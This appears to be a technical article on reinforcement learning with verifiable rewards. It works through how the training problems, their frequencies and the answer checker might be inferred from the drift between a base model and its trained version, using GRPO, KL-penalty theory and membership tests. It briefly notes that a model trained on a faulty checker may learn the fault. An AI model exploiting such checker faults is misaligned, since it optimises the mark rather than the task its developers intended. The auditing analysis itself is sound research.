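# Recovering the training problems, as well as the checker, from how a reasoning model changed

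## What a verifiable-reward objective is made of

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a late stage in the training of many language models. The model answers problems, a program checks and scores each answer, and an update to the weights makes higher-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a learned model of human preferences supplies the score. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR for a procedure that kept the RLHF objective but replaced the preference model with a verification function.

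The task is to work out, from two sets of weights and no documentation, which problems a model practised on, in what proportions, and what rule decided whether an answer counted as right. One set of weights is the base model, meaning the checkpoint from which the RLVR stage started, and the other is the model that stage produced. The problems, together with how often training drew each one, form the prompt distribution D. The program that marked the answers is the checker, V. The evidence is the drift, the difference between the two models.

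For one well-known model much of the answer is public. DeepSeek, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the prompts it used for reinforcement learning and how it marked them:

| Domain | Prompts | What earned the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | final answer matches the reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | program passes hidden test cases or unit tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | chosen option is the correct one |
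| Logic | 15,000 | automatic check of an option or a number |
| General | 66,000 | score from learned reward models |

Even this does not fully describe D and V. The general prompts, which involve no verifiable reward, make up 45 per cent of the list, but DeepSeek used them only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning. A prompt type's share of the list can therefore differ greatly from its share of the prompts drawn during training. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags, and for keeping its reasoning in one language.

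### One training step

Training tries to raise the average mark:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[V(x,y)\big]=\sum_x D(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,V(x,y)$$

Here x is a problem, y a response, θ the weights, and π the policy, which is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. If V gives 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the inner sum is the pass rate p(x), the probability that a sampled response earns a 1, and J is the pass rate averaged over D. The formula multiplies the two unknowns, D and V, so doubling how often a problem comes up has the same effect on J as doubling the marks for its responses.

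*DeepSeekMath* (2024) similarly divides post-training methods into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that turns the two into a gradient. Anyone working backwards therefore has a third unknown, the algorithm. The paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek later used for R1. One step of GRPO goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of problems from D. For R1-Zero, the variant of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, the batch held 32.
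2. Sample a group of responses to each problem from the current policy (16 per problem for R1-Zero, 64 in the earlier mathematics model).
3. Run V on every response.
4. Convert the marks into group-normalised advantages: subtract the group's mean mark from each mark and divide by the group's standard deviation.
5. Change the weights so that the tokens of responses with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so.

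If two responses in a group of eight are correct, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, and the training step shifts probability from the six wrong responses to the two correct ones. Every token in a response carries the same advantage, including any false starts in a response that reached the correct answer.

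If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. Rare successes get a larger push, and so do rare failures on easy problems, because the standard deviation shrinks when nearly all the marks agree. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the biases in how GRPO computes advantages. The normalisation also removes information about which two numbers the checker uses as marks before the weights are updated. If the original eight responses were marked +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the mean would become −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, but the advantages would not change.

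GRPO also clips its updates. It compares each token's probability under the policy being updated with its probability under the policy that produced the latest samples. Changes beyond a set band (20 per cent either way is a common default) don't improve the objective any further. Because the comparison is always with the latest sampling policy, clipping limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it ends up from its base.

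### The reference penalty and its closed form

A different term does tie the model to a starting point. The reference penalty charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the base:

$$J(\theta)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, taken over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes it.

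With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has an exact formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation, building on earlier work. For a single problem x, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{V(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{V(x,y)/\beta}$$

Some rearranging turns the penalised objective for that problem into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The policy has no influence on Z, and the divergence cannot go below zero, which it reaches only when the two distributions coincide. So π\* is the optimum. Taking logs gives

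$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{V(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

This would be useful to someone with both models, because the log ratio between them is the checker's score, rescaled, minus a constant for each prompt. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, work out the formula for a 0/1 checker, where Z becomes 1 − p + p·e^(1/β) and p is the base model's pass rate. With p = 0.25 and β = 1, every correct response has a log ratio of +0.64 and every wrong one has −0.36. An auditor could sample responses, compute their log ratios and sort them into right and wrong without seeing the checker.

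The formula still does not fully determine the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A problem on which the checker passes every response therefore looks identical to one on which it fails every response, because the log ratio is zero for every response in both cases.

More importantly here, D does not appear in the closed form. The derivation assumes that the policy can take any shape on each prompt independently, so there are no trade-offs between problems, and a problem that makes up a millionth of D has the same kind of optimum as one that makes up a tenth. The objective imposes no condition on problems outside D. Where the closed form holds, it therefore carries information about V but none about D's proportions. Any trace of those proportions must come from the ways real training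 departs from the ideal, such as sharing weights across all problems and running for a limited number of steps. This conclusion is a deduction rather than an experimental result.

### Training without the penalty

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped the penalty term in *DAPO* (2025), which describes a modified GRPO together with its code and data. They reasoned that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning will diverge a good deal from its initial distribution anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. Practice still varies, as *DéjàQ* (2026) includes the penalty in the RLVR objective while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out.

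Without the penalty, β is zero and the closed form divides by zero. More importantly, J alone has no single best policy. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.1. With the penalty, the optimum keeps them equally likely for any positive β. Without it, always giving the first solution scores 1, as does always giving the second or any mixture of the two. Which of these policies training reaches depends on chance in the early samples, the order of the problems and the learning rate. As β shrinks towards zero, π\* approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers. Training without the penalty may well end near that policy, but the objective doesn't require it. The drift therefore reflects the path training took, which depends on D and V together.

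The closed form may not hold even when the published recipe includes a penalty. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a penalty coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty therefore measured distance from 26 different models in turn, and the auditor has only the first, the original base model.

*DAPO*'s other relevant change is a filter it calls dynamic sampling. If all the responses to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage in the group is zero and the problem contributes no gradient. The number of all-correct groups kept growing during training, so each batch had fewer useful problems. DAPO therefore discards every problem whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) restates this rule as keeping only the prompts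 whose observed pass rate is strictly between 0 and 1.

So only some of the problems in the file shaped the model. DAPO samples 16 responses per problem, and if the samples are independent, a problem with pass rate p is kept with probability 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is practically certain at p = 0.5, about 56 per cent at p = 0.95, and about 15 per cent at p = 0.01. The effective training distribution is D reweighted by how strongly each prompt moved the policy, and it is the most that a comparison of the two models could be expected to show directly. Because p is the pass rate under V, a stricter checker would have let a different set of problems through.

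The choice of checker also affected D before training began, so a good guess about the problems narrows down what the checker could be. The DAPO researchers wanted answers that a simple rule could compare, so they built a set of 17,000 problems, kept or rewritten so that each had an integer answer. Where the original answer was of the form (a + √b)/c, a language model reworded the question to ask for a + b + c. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

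The DAPO checker scored length as well as correctness. It gave +1 or −1 for the answer, then subtracted a length penalty that grew from zero at 16,384 tokens to a full point at 20,480. A correct response of 18,432 tokens would have scored 0.5.

### Three ways to measure the drift

The most direct measure is the difference between a response's total log probability under the trained model and under the base model, given the same prompt. Averaged over responses sampled from the trained model, this difference is the KL divergence from the base on that prompt. Computing it requires token-level probabilities from both models. Comparing pass rates is coarser, but requires only sampled text from both models and a program to grade it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use both pass rates and probabilities in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*. They assume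 that the auditor has the released model, the base checkpoint or something very close to it, and a reimplemented checker. Assuming a reimplemented checker is reasonable for mathematics, where most checkers will agree on most answers, but it presupposes part of what one might want to find out.

Activations are the internal vectors a network computes while producing its output. An auditor can run the same text through both models and subtract one model's activations at a chosen layer from the other's. The difference shows how the processing of that text has changed, even where the output is nearly the same. The auditor needs access to both models' activations, which in practice means having the weights.

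The third measure subtracts the base model's weights from the trained model's weights, matrix by matrix. It needs both weight files but no prompts, which is an advantage because drift in outputs or activations only shows up on the prompts someone thought to try. However, the weight difference combines the contributions of every training problem, without labels to show which problem contributed what.

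All of these need the base model. Liu and colleagues argue that access to it is realistic for openly released models, because developers who release a derivative usually have to disclose the model family it came from, and fingerprinting can often identify the family when they don't.

### What someone might want back

"Recovering D" can refer to several targets, which differ in difficulty. The narrowest is to determine whether one exact problem was in the training set. Membership tests score how likely this is. A looser target is a problem type. An auditor might conclude that training included competition questions of the "find a + b + c" kind without being able to name one of them. A third target is the share of each domain, such as the split between mathematics, code and science in DeepSeek's table. Success at one target does not guarantee success at another. A test that picks out individual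 problems fairly well could still give a poor estimate of shares if it works better on mathematics than on code. Someone could also get the shares roughly right while knowing nothing about any particular problem.

People want the answers for several reasons, which call for different targets. One reason is that developers withhold their training recipes. The DAPO researchers complained in March 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details of how they trained their reasoning models. The researchers' first attempt with plain GRPO scored 30 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, while DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same base model. Knowing the domain shares and problem types would help reconstruct such recipes. Anyone who relies on a benchmark score wants to know whether the benchmark's questions were in D, which requires identifying individual problems.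 So does addressing the concern that motivates Liu and colleagues, that a competitor may train without permission on a private problem set that a company has paid for.

The remaining reason concerns V. A model that learned from a faulty checker may have learned the fault, so an auditor would want to know what training actually rewarded. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, attempt to recover this for RLHF. They sample responses from the trained model and its base, train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response from a set of the base's, and use that network's score as the reconstructed reward. In their tests, the reconstructed reward correlated with the true one at about 0.89. They acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same policy and settle for one that accounts for the observed shift. But the method starts from the closed form, which assumes a penalty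 and uses the base model as the reference, and a recipe like DAPO has neither the penalty nor the reference.

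## How prompt frequency, reward scale and difficulty combine in the drift

Because the average mark J multiplies D by V, frequency can be exchanged for reward. Suppose one developer trains with D and V and no reference penalty. A second developer draws the same problems with different frequencies, D′, and changes the marks to compensate:

$$V'(x,y)=\frac{D(x)}{D'(x)}\,V(x,y)+c(x)$$

Here c(x) is any amount that depends on the problem but not on the response. Substituting this into the objective gives

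$$J'(\theta)=\sum_x D'(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,V'(x,y)=J(\theta)+\sum_x D'(x)\,c(x)$$

The extra sum does not depend on the weights, so J and J′ have the same gradient everywhere. If both developers start from the same base model and follow that gradient exactly, they pass through the same weights and release the same model. An auditor who compares the released model's outputs, activations or weights with the base model's cannot tell which developer trained it.

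This is the only ambiguity. Suppose J and J′ differ by the same constant for every policy. Then D(x)V(x,y) − D′(x)V′(x,y) must be the same for all responses to a given problem, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would change J and J′ by different amounts. Knowing J exactly therefore determines D(x)V(x,y) up to a term that depends only on x.

These results follow algebraically from the definition of J, and real runs match them only approximately. Two visits at reward 1 differ slightly from one visit at reward 2, because the second visit starts from updated weights and uses a new sample of responses. The difference shrinks with the step size and would be very hard to detect by comparing two weight files. With a reference penalty, prompt frequency and reward scale are no longer interchangeable, because drawing a problem twice as often doubles both its reward and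 its penalty, while doubling the reward leaves the penalty unchanged.

### Two domains, worked through

An idealised model has separate parameters for algebra and geometry, so practice in one has no effect on the other. Each visit to a domain adds 0.1 × reward to the log-odds of a correct answer there. Both domains start at a pass rate of 0.2, or odds of 0.25.

Thirty algebra visits at reward 1 add 3 to the log-odds. The odds become 0.25 × e³ ≈ 5.02, and the pass rate is about 0.83. Ten geometry visits at reward 1 add 1, which brings the odds to 0.68 and the pass rate to about 0.40. Other recipes end in exactly the same place:

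| Algebra | Geometry | Algebra's share of visits | Log-odds gained | Final pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 visits at reward 1 | 10 visits at reward 1 | 75% | 3 and 1 | 0.83 and 0.40 |
| 20 visits at reward 1.5 | 20 visits at reward 0.5 | 50% | 3 and 1 | 0.83 and 0.40 |
| 10 visits at reward 3 | 30 visits at reward 1/3 | 25% | 3 and 1 | 0.83 and 0.40 |

An auditor who treats the drift as a measure of prompt frequency would report a 3:1 ratio of algebra to geometry in every case. For the last recipe, that would put the two domains in the wrong order.

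### Fixing the marks

Assuming that the checker marks every response exactly 0 or 1 is enough to recover both D and V from J. Whatever the unknown term in x, the highest and lowest values of the product on one problem differ by D(x) × (1 − 0) = D(x), and the checker passes the responses at the higher value. This fails on problems where every response gets the same mark, because the difference is then zero however often training drew the problem.

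The assumption can be a little weaker, because the gap between the marks for a pass and a fail only has to be the same on every problem. Marks of +1 and −1 work as well as 1 and 0, since the auditor wants shares and a common factor cancels. In the table above, only the first recipe has the same gap on every problem.

Real rewards often don't have the same gap between right and wrong answers in every domain. Bae and colleagues' experiments used a total reward between 0 and 3. Accuracy earned up to one point and correct formatting another, in steps of 0.2. The third point depended on the proportion of characters that were letters, symbols or spaces. If wrong answers in one domain also tend to break the format, the reward gap is wider in that domain, which makes it look more frequent than it was.

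Group normalisation removes the effect of reward scale, because rescaling or shifting all the rewards on a problem leaves the advantages unchanged. Doubling the reward for algebra then does nothing, but drawing algebra twice as often still matters. In the idealised example, if each visit counts as a reward of 1 after normalisation, the second recipe would add 2 to the log-odds in both domains and raise both pass rates to about 0.65, so the auditor would correctly report equal shares.

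*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) works out the extreme case, a group of two responses. After normalisation, only the sign of the difference between the two rewards remains, so a finely graded checker acts as a ranking. Larger groups also preserve the relative spacing of the rewards. Marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 give different advantages from marks of 0, 0.9 and 1, but the same advantages as marks of 0, 5 and 10. If the checker gives only two marks on a problem, normalisation preserves only which responses got the higher one.

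Some recipes subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. This preserves the reward's scale, so scale and prompt frequency can again substitute for each other in the drift. Adam and similar optimisers remove some of the scale by dividing each weight's gradient by a running average of its size, so multiplying every reward by the same factor changes very little. This does not help to separate D from V, because it leaves the ratio between the domains' rewards unchanged.

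### Identification up to shaping

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, have described ambiguities of this kind in detail. For each kind of evidence, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) ask in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* which changes to the reward would leave that evidence unchanged. The evidence determines the reward "up to" the set of all such changes. Their results assume unlimited data, so they set an upper limit on what any method could learn about the reward from that evidence.

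One theorem concerns policies that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best, including the optimal policy under an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its choices. The optimal policy under a reference penalty has the same form, with V + β log π_ref as the reward, and an auditor who has the base model can subtract β log π_ref. Such a policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change that leave the policy the same. The more important is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and Φ is zero wherever an episode ends.

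If we treat an RLVR problem as the starting state and the whole response as a single action that ends the episode, shaping subtracts Φ(x) from every mark on problem x. This is the same term as c(x) and the per-prompt constant in Rafailov and colleagues' result. If each token counts as an action, shaping allows more changes. A checker could add reward for a promising half-finished solution and subtract it later, and the optimal soft policy would be the same as for a checker that marks only the final answer. The other permitted change, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while preserving the average, has no effect here because appending a token has only one possible outcome.

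A fully optimal policy carries much less information. Skalse and colleagues show that it determines the reward only up to changes that preserve the set of optimal actions, and only if the policy gives every optimal action some probability. In the one-response setting, the policy shows only which responses share the top mark on each problem. Multiplying the marks by a different positive factor on every problem preserves that set, so the exchange between frequency and reward is part of this larger ambiguity, though it is not a case of shaping, which only adds and subtracts. The set of top-marked responses would still determine a 0/1 checker on any problem where some responses pass and some fail. But training without a penalty can settle on one of several correct solutions, and the correct solutions it abandons then look wrong.

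These theorems apply only if the policy is optimal or soft-optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such an assumption a behavioural model, a rule for how the observed policy depends on the reward. They treat a wrong behavioural model as a separate source of error from ambiguity. A language model trained for a fixed number of steps fits none of the standard rules. An auditor also cannot simply infer the rule along with the reward. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that learning both at once, with a preference for jointly simple explanations, always admits degenerate solutions. In RLVR, the behavioural model is the training algorithm together with the point at which it stopped. An auditor who has to guess these is in a much weaker position than one who knows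 them.

### What convergence erases

If every problem has its own parameters, J is a sum of independent terms D(x)p(x), where D(x) is the frequency of problem x and p(x) is its pass rate. Training can maximize each term without lowering the others, and the positive factor D(x) does not change which policies maximize a term. The set of best policies therefore depends on which problems D contains, not on their frequencies. The same is true with a reference penalty, as the closed form showed.

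Several published results, derived for other purposes, have this form. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the counterpart of the closed form for an entropy bonus. The calculation involves a single state and doesn't depend on how often the agent reaches it. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the corresponding formula for GRPO with a penalty. The optimum for a question in each round depends on the reference model, β and the question's pass rate in the previous round. His formula implies that the log ratios of right and wrong responses differ by 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), where p is that earlier pass rate. This difference doesn't depend on the question's frequency or the size of the checker's marks.

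The decision problems of Skalse and colleagues include a distribution over starting states, which corresponds to D. But neither of the two changes that limit what an observer can learn from a soft policy involves this distribution.

If the idealised example runs ten times longer, with 300 algebra visits and 100 geometry visits at reward 1, the log-odds rise by 30 for algebra and 10 for geometry. Geometry then fails about once in 5,500 attempts and algebra less than once in a trillion. Samples of a thousand responses from each domain would probably contain no mistakes, so they would not show the three-to-one ratio.

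Prompt frequencies can survive in a few ways. The simplest is that training stops early, after only a few visits to each problem, which seems to be normal. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of how easy and hard problems affect training, used 7,500 training problems in batches of 128, and the checkpoints it analyses run to step 58. That makes 7,424 visits, or roughly one per problem.

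Shared parameters can also preserve information about prompt frequencies, since improving one domain may then worsen another. Suppose a single habit helps on algebra and hurts on geometry, and the model shows it with probability q in both domains. If the habit decides whether the answer is right, J is D_a q + D_g(1 − q), where D_a and D_g are the two domains' shares of D. Without a penalty, the optimum is q = 1 whenever algebra is more than half of D, so an auditor would learn which domain was larger but could not tell an algebra share of 51 per cent from one of 99. With a penalty, the optimum shifts the log-odds of the habit by (D_a − D_g)/β, and someone who knows β could calculate the exact shares. How much real domains share is an empirical question. Limited capacity has a similar effect, because a model that cannot fit every problem maximises J by fitting those with the most weight in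 it.

Stopping training early makes D easier to recover but V harder. At a penalised optimum, the log ratios give the checker's scores but no longer reflect how often training drew each problem. Partway through training, they still reflect that frequency, but a small log ratio might mean that the checker scored the response poorly, that the policy had hardly sampled it yet, or that training had rarely drawn the problem.

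### The weight of difficulty

The fixed factor per visit in the worked example left out difficulty. To put it back, start from the gradient of a single problem's pass rate. Let g_right(x) be the average gradient of log π over the correct responses to x, and g_wrong(x) the average over the wrong ones. Probabilities always sum to one, so the average over all responses is zero, which means p·g_right + (1 − p)·g_wrong = 0. With a 0/1 checker, the gradient of the pass rate is p·g_right, and combining the two gives

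$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_x D(x)\,p(x)\big(1-p(x)\big)\,\big[g_{\text{right}}(x)-g_{\text{wrong}}(x)\big]$$

Under a plain policy gradient, the expected update from a problem scales with D(x)p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the pass rate p is one half and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. In *LearnAlign*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove the special case with one right and one wrong answer, and use p(1 − p) to choose which training problems to keep.

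Li and colleagues describe the gradient's length as proportional to p(1 − p) for a fixed problem and fixed weights. But fixing the problem and the weights also fixes p, so the claim is informative only when comparing problems, and it then assumes that the bracketed difference has about the same length for each one. Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption. They note that longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, and they designed their method to correct for this. An auditor may therefore find that a domain with short answers leaves more drift per visit than a domain with long ones.

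Group normalisation divides each problem's contribution by the standard deviation of its marks, √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update scales with D(x)√(p(1 − p)). *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the exact version for a finite group in which a fraction p̂ of the responses is correct. Each correct response has an advantage of √((1 − p̂)/p̂), and the total push towards correct responses is √(p̂(1 − p̂)). With two correct out of eight, the total push is 0.25 × 1.73 ≈ 0.43.

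Other papers describe the same weighting in ways that can look contradictory. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes GRPO with very large groups as gradient ascent on 2 arcsin √p rather than on p. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) plots GRPO's weight first as a U-shaped curve, highest for very easy and very hard problems, and then as a flat line. The descriptions differ in which gradient the weight multiplies. On the gradient of p, the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is U-shaped, while on the gradient of arcsin √p it is constant, apart from a ramp at each end that narrows as groups get larger. The update to the model's parameters is still largest for problems of medium difficulty, because the gradient of p contains a factor of p(1 − p).

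Finite groups make the ends weaker still, because a group whose marks all agree contributes nothing. A group of eight is informative with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. Averaging √(p̂(1 − p̂)) over all the groups that might occur gives the expected weight per visit:

| Pass rate | Chance that a group of 8 is informative | Plain weight, p(1 − p) | Normalised weight, very large groups | Normalised weight, groups of 8 |
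|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The values for 0.1 and 0.01 are the same as for 0.9 and 0.99. With groups of eight, a problem at a pass rate of 0.99 would have to come up about 18 times to match the expected weight of one visit to a problem at 0.5. DAPO discards the uninformative groups and refills the batch, which makes every step larger but doesn't change these ratios, because the discarded groups had no weight.

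### How well the evidence supports the weighting

Bae and colleagues offer a bound that ties difficulty to drift. For the optimal policy π\* under a reference penalty, with a 0/1 checker, they state that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi^*\big)\;\ge\;\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

where p is the base model's pass rate and the divergence averages over responses from the base model. The right-hand side peaks at p = 0.5, and they take this as a reason to train on problems of intermediate difficulty.

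The proof assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1 and drops the higher-order terms, so it establishes only an approximation for a very heavy penalty. The formula fails as a lower bound because the exact divergence, log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β, can be smaller. At p = 0.9 and β = 1, the exact value is 0.035, while the supposed minimum is 0.045. The gap is much larger at the coefficients used in practice. Li and colleagues trained with β = 0.04, for which the exact value at p = 0.5 is about 11.8 and the bound is about 78.

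With so light a penalty, the optimum lies furthest from the base model on hard problems. The exact divergence is about 20 at p = 0.1, 12 at p = 0.5 and 2 at p = 0.9. This is consistent with the p(1 − p) weighting, which describes the size of a single step, while the divergence describes the whole distance to the optimum. But the bound doesn't support the weighting when the penalty is small, and it is meaningless when β is zero. It is exact at p = 0 and p = 1, where the penalised optimum is the base model itself.

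The training results of Bae and colleagues are better evidence. They kept only problems on which the current model's observed pass rate fell in a middle band, and they report outperforming plain GRPO with fewer than half as many updates. We would expect this if many problems in an ordinary batch contribute little. The evidence is still indirect, because the results concern benchmark scores rather than how far each problem moved the weights.

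*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests this more directly. The paper sampled 512 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. It then ran GRPO on only 190 problems, each with responses that were either all correct or all wrong. The advantages vanished, and the paper reports that the reference penalty dominated the remaining updates. The default penalty coefficient in its experiments was 0.001. With no penalty, the formulas predict no policy update from a group whose responses all get the same mark.

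All 190 problems were in D, and training drew them repeatedly, but a comparison with the base model would still find almost no trace of them. There might be a faint trace, because a problem can give 512 identical results without having a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.5 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance of failing 512 times in a row, and about 4 per cent of its groups of eight would contain a success.

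The same paper shows why a problem's difficulty at the start of training is a poor guide to its total weight. Each training run used a single problem, and ten of these problems were ones the base model had failed in all eight attempts. On three of the ten, the reward was still zero at the end, and the resulting models scored between 62.8 and 64.0 per cent on MATH-500, a standard test on which the base model had scored 64.0. On the other seven, the reward reached at least 0.98, and the MATH-500 scores ranged from 48.0 to 71.4. A very hard problem has almost no weight until a sampled response succeeds, which is partly a matter of luck. After that, its weight can grow quickly as its pass rate moves through the middle of the range.

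### The effective training distribution

Adding up a problem's weight over the whole run gives the effective training distribution:

$$D_{\text{eff}}(x)\;\propto\; D(x)\sum_t \eta_t\, w\big(p_t(x)\big)$$

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, p_t(x) is the pass rate at that step, and w is the difficulty weight, either p(1 − p) or its normalised version. This formula is derived from the assumptions above and ignores differences in gradient length between problems.

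D and D_eff can differ a good deal. In an example using the model without sharing, each visit adds 0.1 × √(p(1 − p)) to the log-odds, where p is the current pass rate. Algebra starts at a pass rate of 0.5 and geometry at 0.02. After 20 visits each, algebra has gained about 0.96 in log-odds and geometry about 0.30. An auditor who treated these gains as shares of the training problems would put algebra at 76 per cent, although training drew the two equally often.

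In this idealised world the auditor could correct the error. Let h be the square root of the odds minus the reciprocal of that square root. For small steps, each visit raises h by 0.05, whatever the difficulty. Algebra's h rises from 0 to 1 and geometry's from about −6.86 to −5.86, so each had 20 visits. If the parameters are separate, an auditor who knows the algorithm and has a checker to measure pass rates can therefore work out D from the base and trained models on the problems that training left unfinished.

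The correction breaks down as a problem's pass rate approaches 1. Raising the rate from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 53 visits, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about 435. An auditor who samples 100 responses and finds no mistakes cannot tell whether the rate is 0.99 or 0.999, so the estimated number of visits could be off by hundreds. Learning shared between problems is a bigger obstacle. If a typical problem comes up only once in a run, most of the change in its pass rate must come from practice on other problems, so the change is weak evidence of how often training drew that problem.

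The comparison can therefore estimate only D_eff, summed over problems that moved the model in similar ways. Recovering D from D_eff requires outside knowledge of the algorithm, the marks and the pass rates during training. Even that knowledge would not help with problems that the model always solved or never solved, because two developers whose files differ only in such problems could release exactly the same model.

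## Testing whether a given problem was trained on

Most membership tests for language models check for memorised text. In pretraining, and in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model learns to reproduce written answers, every training example is a fixed string, and training on it makes it more probable. A test can therefore compute the model's loss on a candidate (the average negative log probability of its tokens) and flag candidates with unusually low loss. Min-K%, a common variant, averages over only the least likely tokens. Another variant divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it.

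In RLVR, the model has no fixed string to memorise, because it writes its own answers and the objective doesn't use any published solution.

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RLVR on the same problems. They chose 128 problems from MATH-500 that Qwen2-7B, an older open model, solved in some but not all of 32 attempts. They put half into a pool of 640 GRPO prompts as members and kept the rest out as non-members. Training made exactly two passes through the pool. After two matching passes of SFT, the loss on the reference solutions separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.908. AUC is the probability that a test ranks a random training problem above a random other problem, so 0.5 is chance. After RLVR, the AUC was 0.494, against 0.491 for the base model.

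Training did reach the members, since 59 of the 64 produced at least one group with mixed marks. The loss on the members' reference solutions rose by 0.56 in natural-log units, but the loss on the non-members' solutions rose by the same amount to within 0.01. The model had become less likely to produce the wording of published solutions in general. Dai and colleagues also measured how well the activations at each layer predicted the next token of the reference solution. RLVR changed these predictions by almost the same amount for both groups.

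The difference appeared when they sampled answers. Before training, the model solved members 14.1 per cent of the time and non-members 13.2 per cent. Afterwards it solved 17.0 and 8.8 per cent, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, which barely excludes zero, and more than half of the growth came from non-members getting worse. Still, an auditor should compare what the model does with a problem to what its base model did.

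### DIBA, step by step

Liu and colleagues built a test on this comparison, called Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA). For each candidate problem, the auditor does the following.

1. Sample eight responses from the trained model and eight from the base model.
2. Mark all sixteen with a checker, which gives a pass rate for each model.
3. Go through the trained model's responses token by token and compute r, the base model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. Average r − log r − 1 over the tokens and responses.
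4. On the same responses, average the difference in log probability between the two models, once as it stands and once divided by the response's compressed size.
5. Feed these five numbers to a classifier that combines a random forest with logistic regression.

The quantity in step 3 is zero when both models assign a token the same probability. If the trained model assigns 0.9, the quantity is 0.07 when the base model assigns 0.6 and 0.43 when the base model assigns 0.3. Its average over samples from the trained model estimates that model's KL divergence from the base model on that problem.

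The classifier has to learn from problems whose membership is already known. In the main experiment, these came from the same training run as the test problems, so Liu and colleagues treat the setting as an upper bound. An outside auditor would normally have to train a similar model on public problems and fit the classifier to that model. The labels matter because members don't always differ from non-members in the same direction. In three of the four runs, the members that DIBA identified most confidently had unusually high divergence, but in the fourth their feature values were unusually low.

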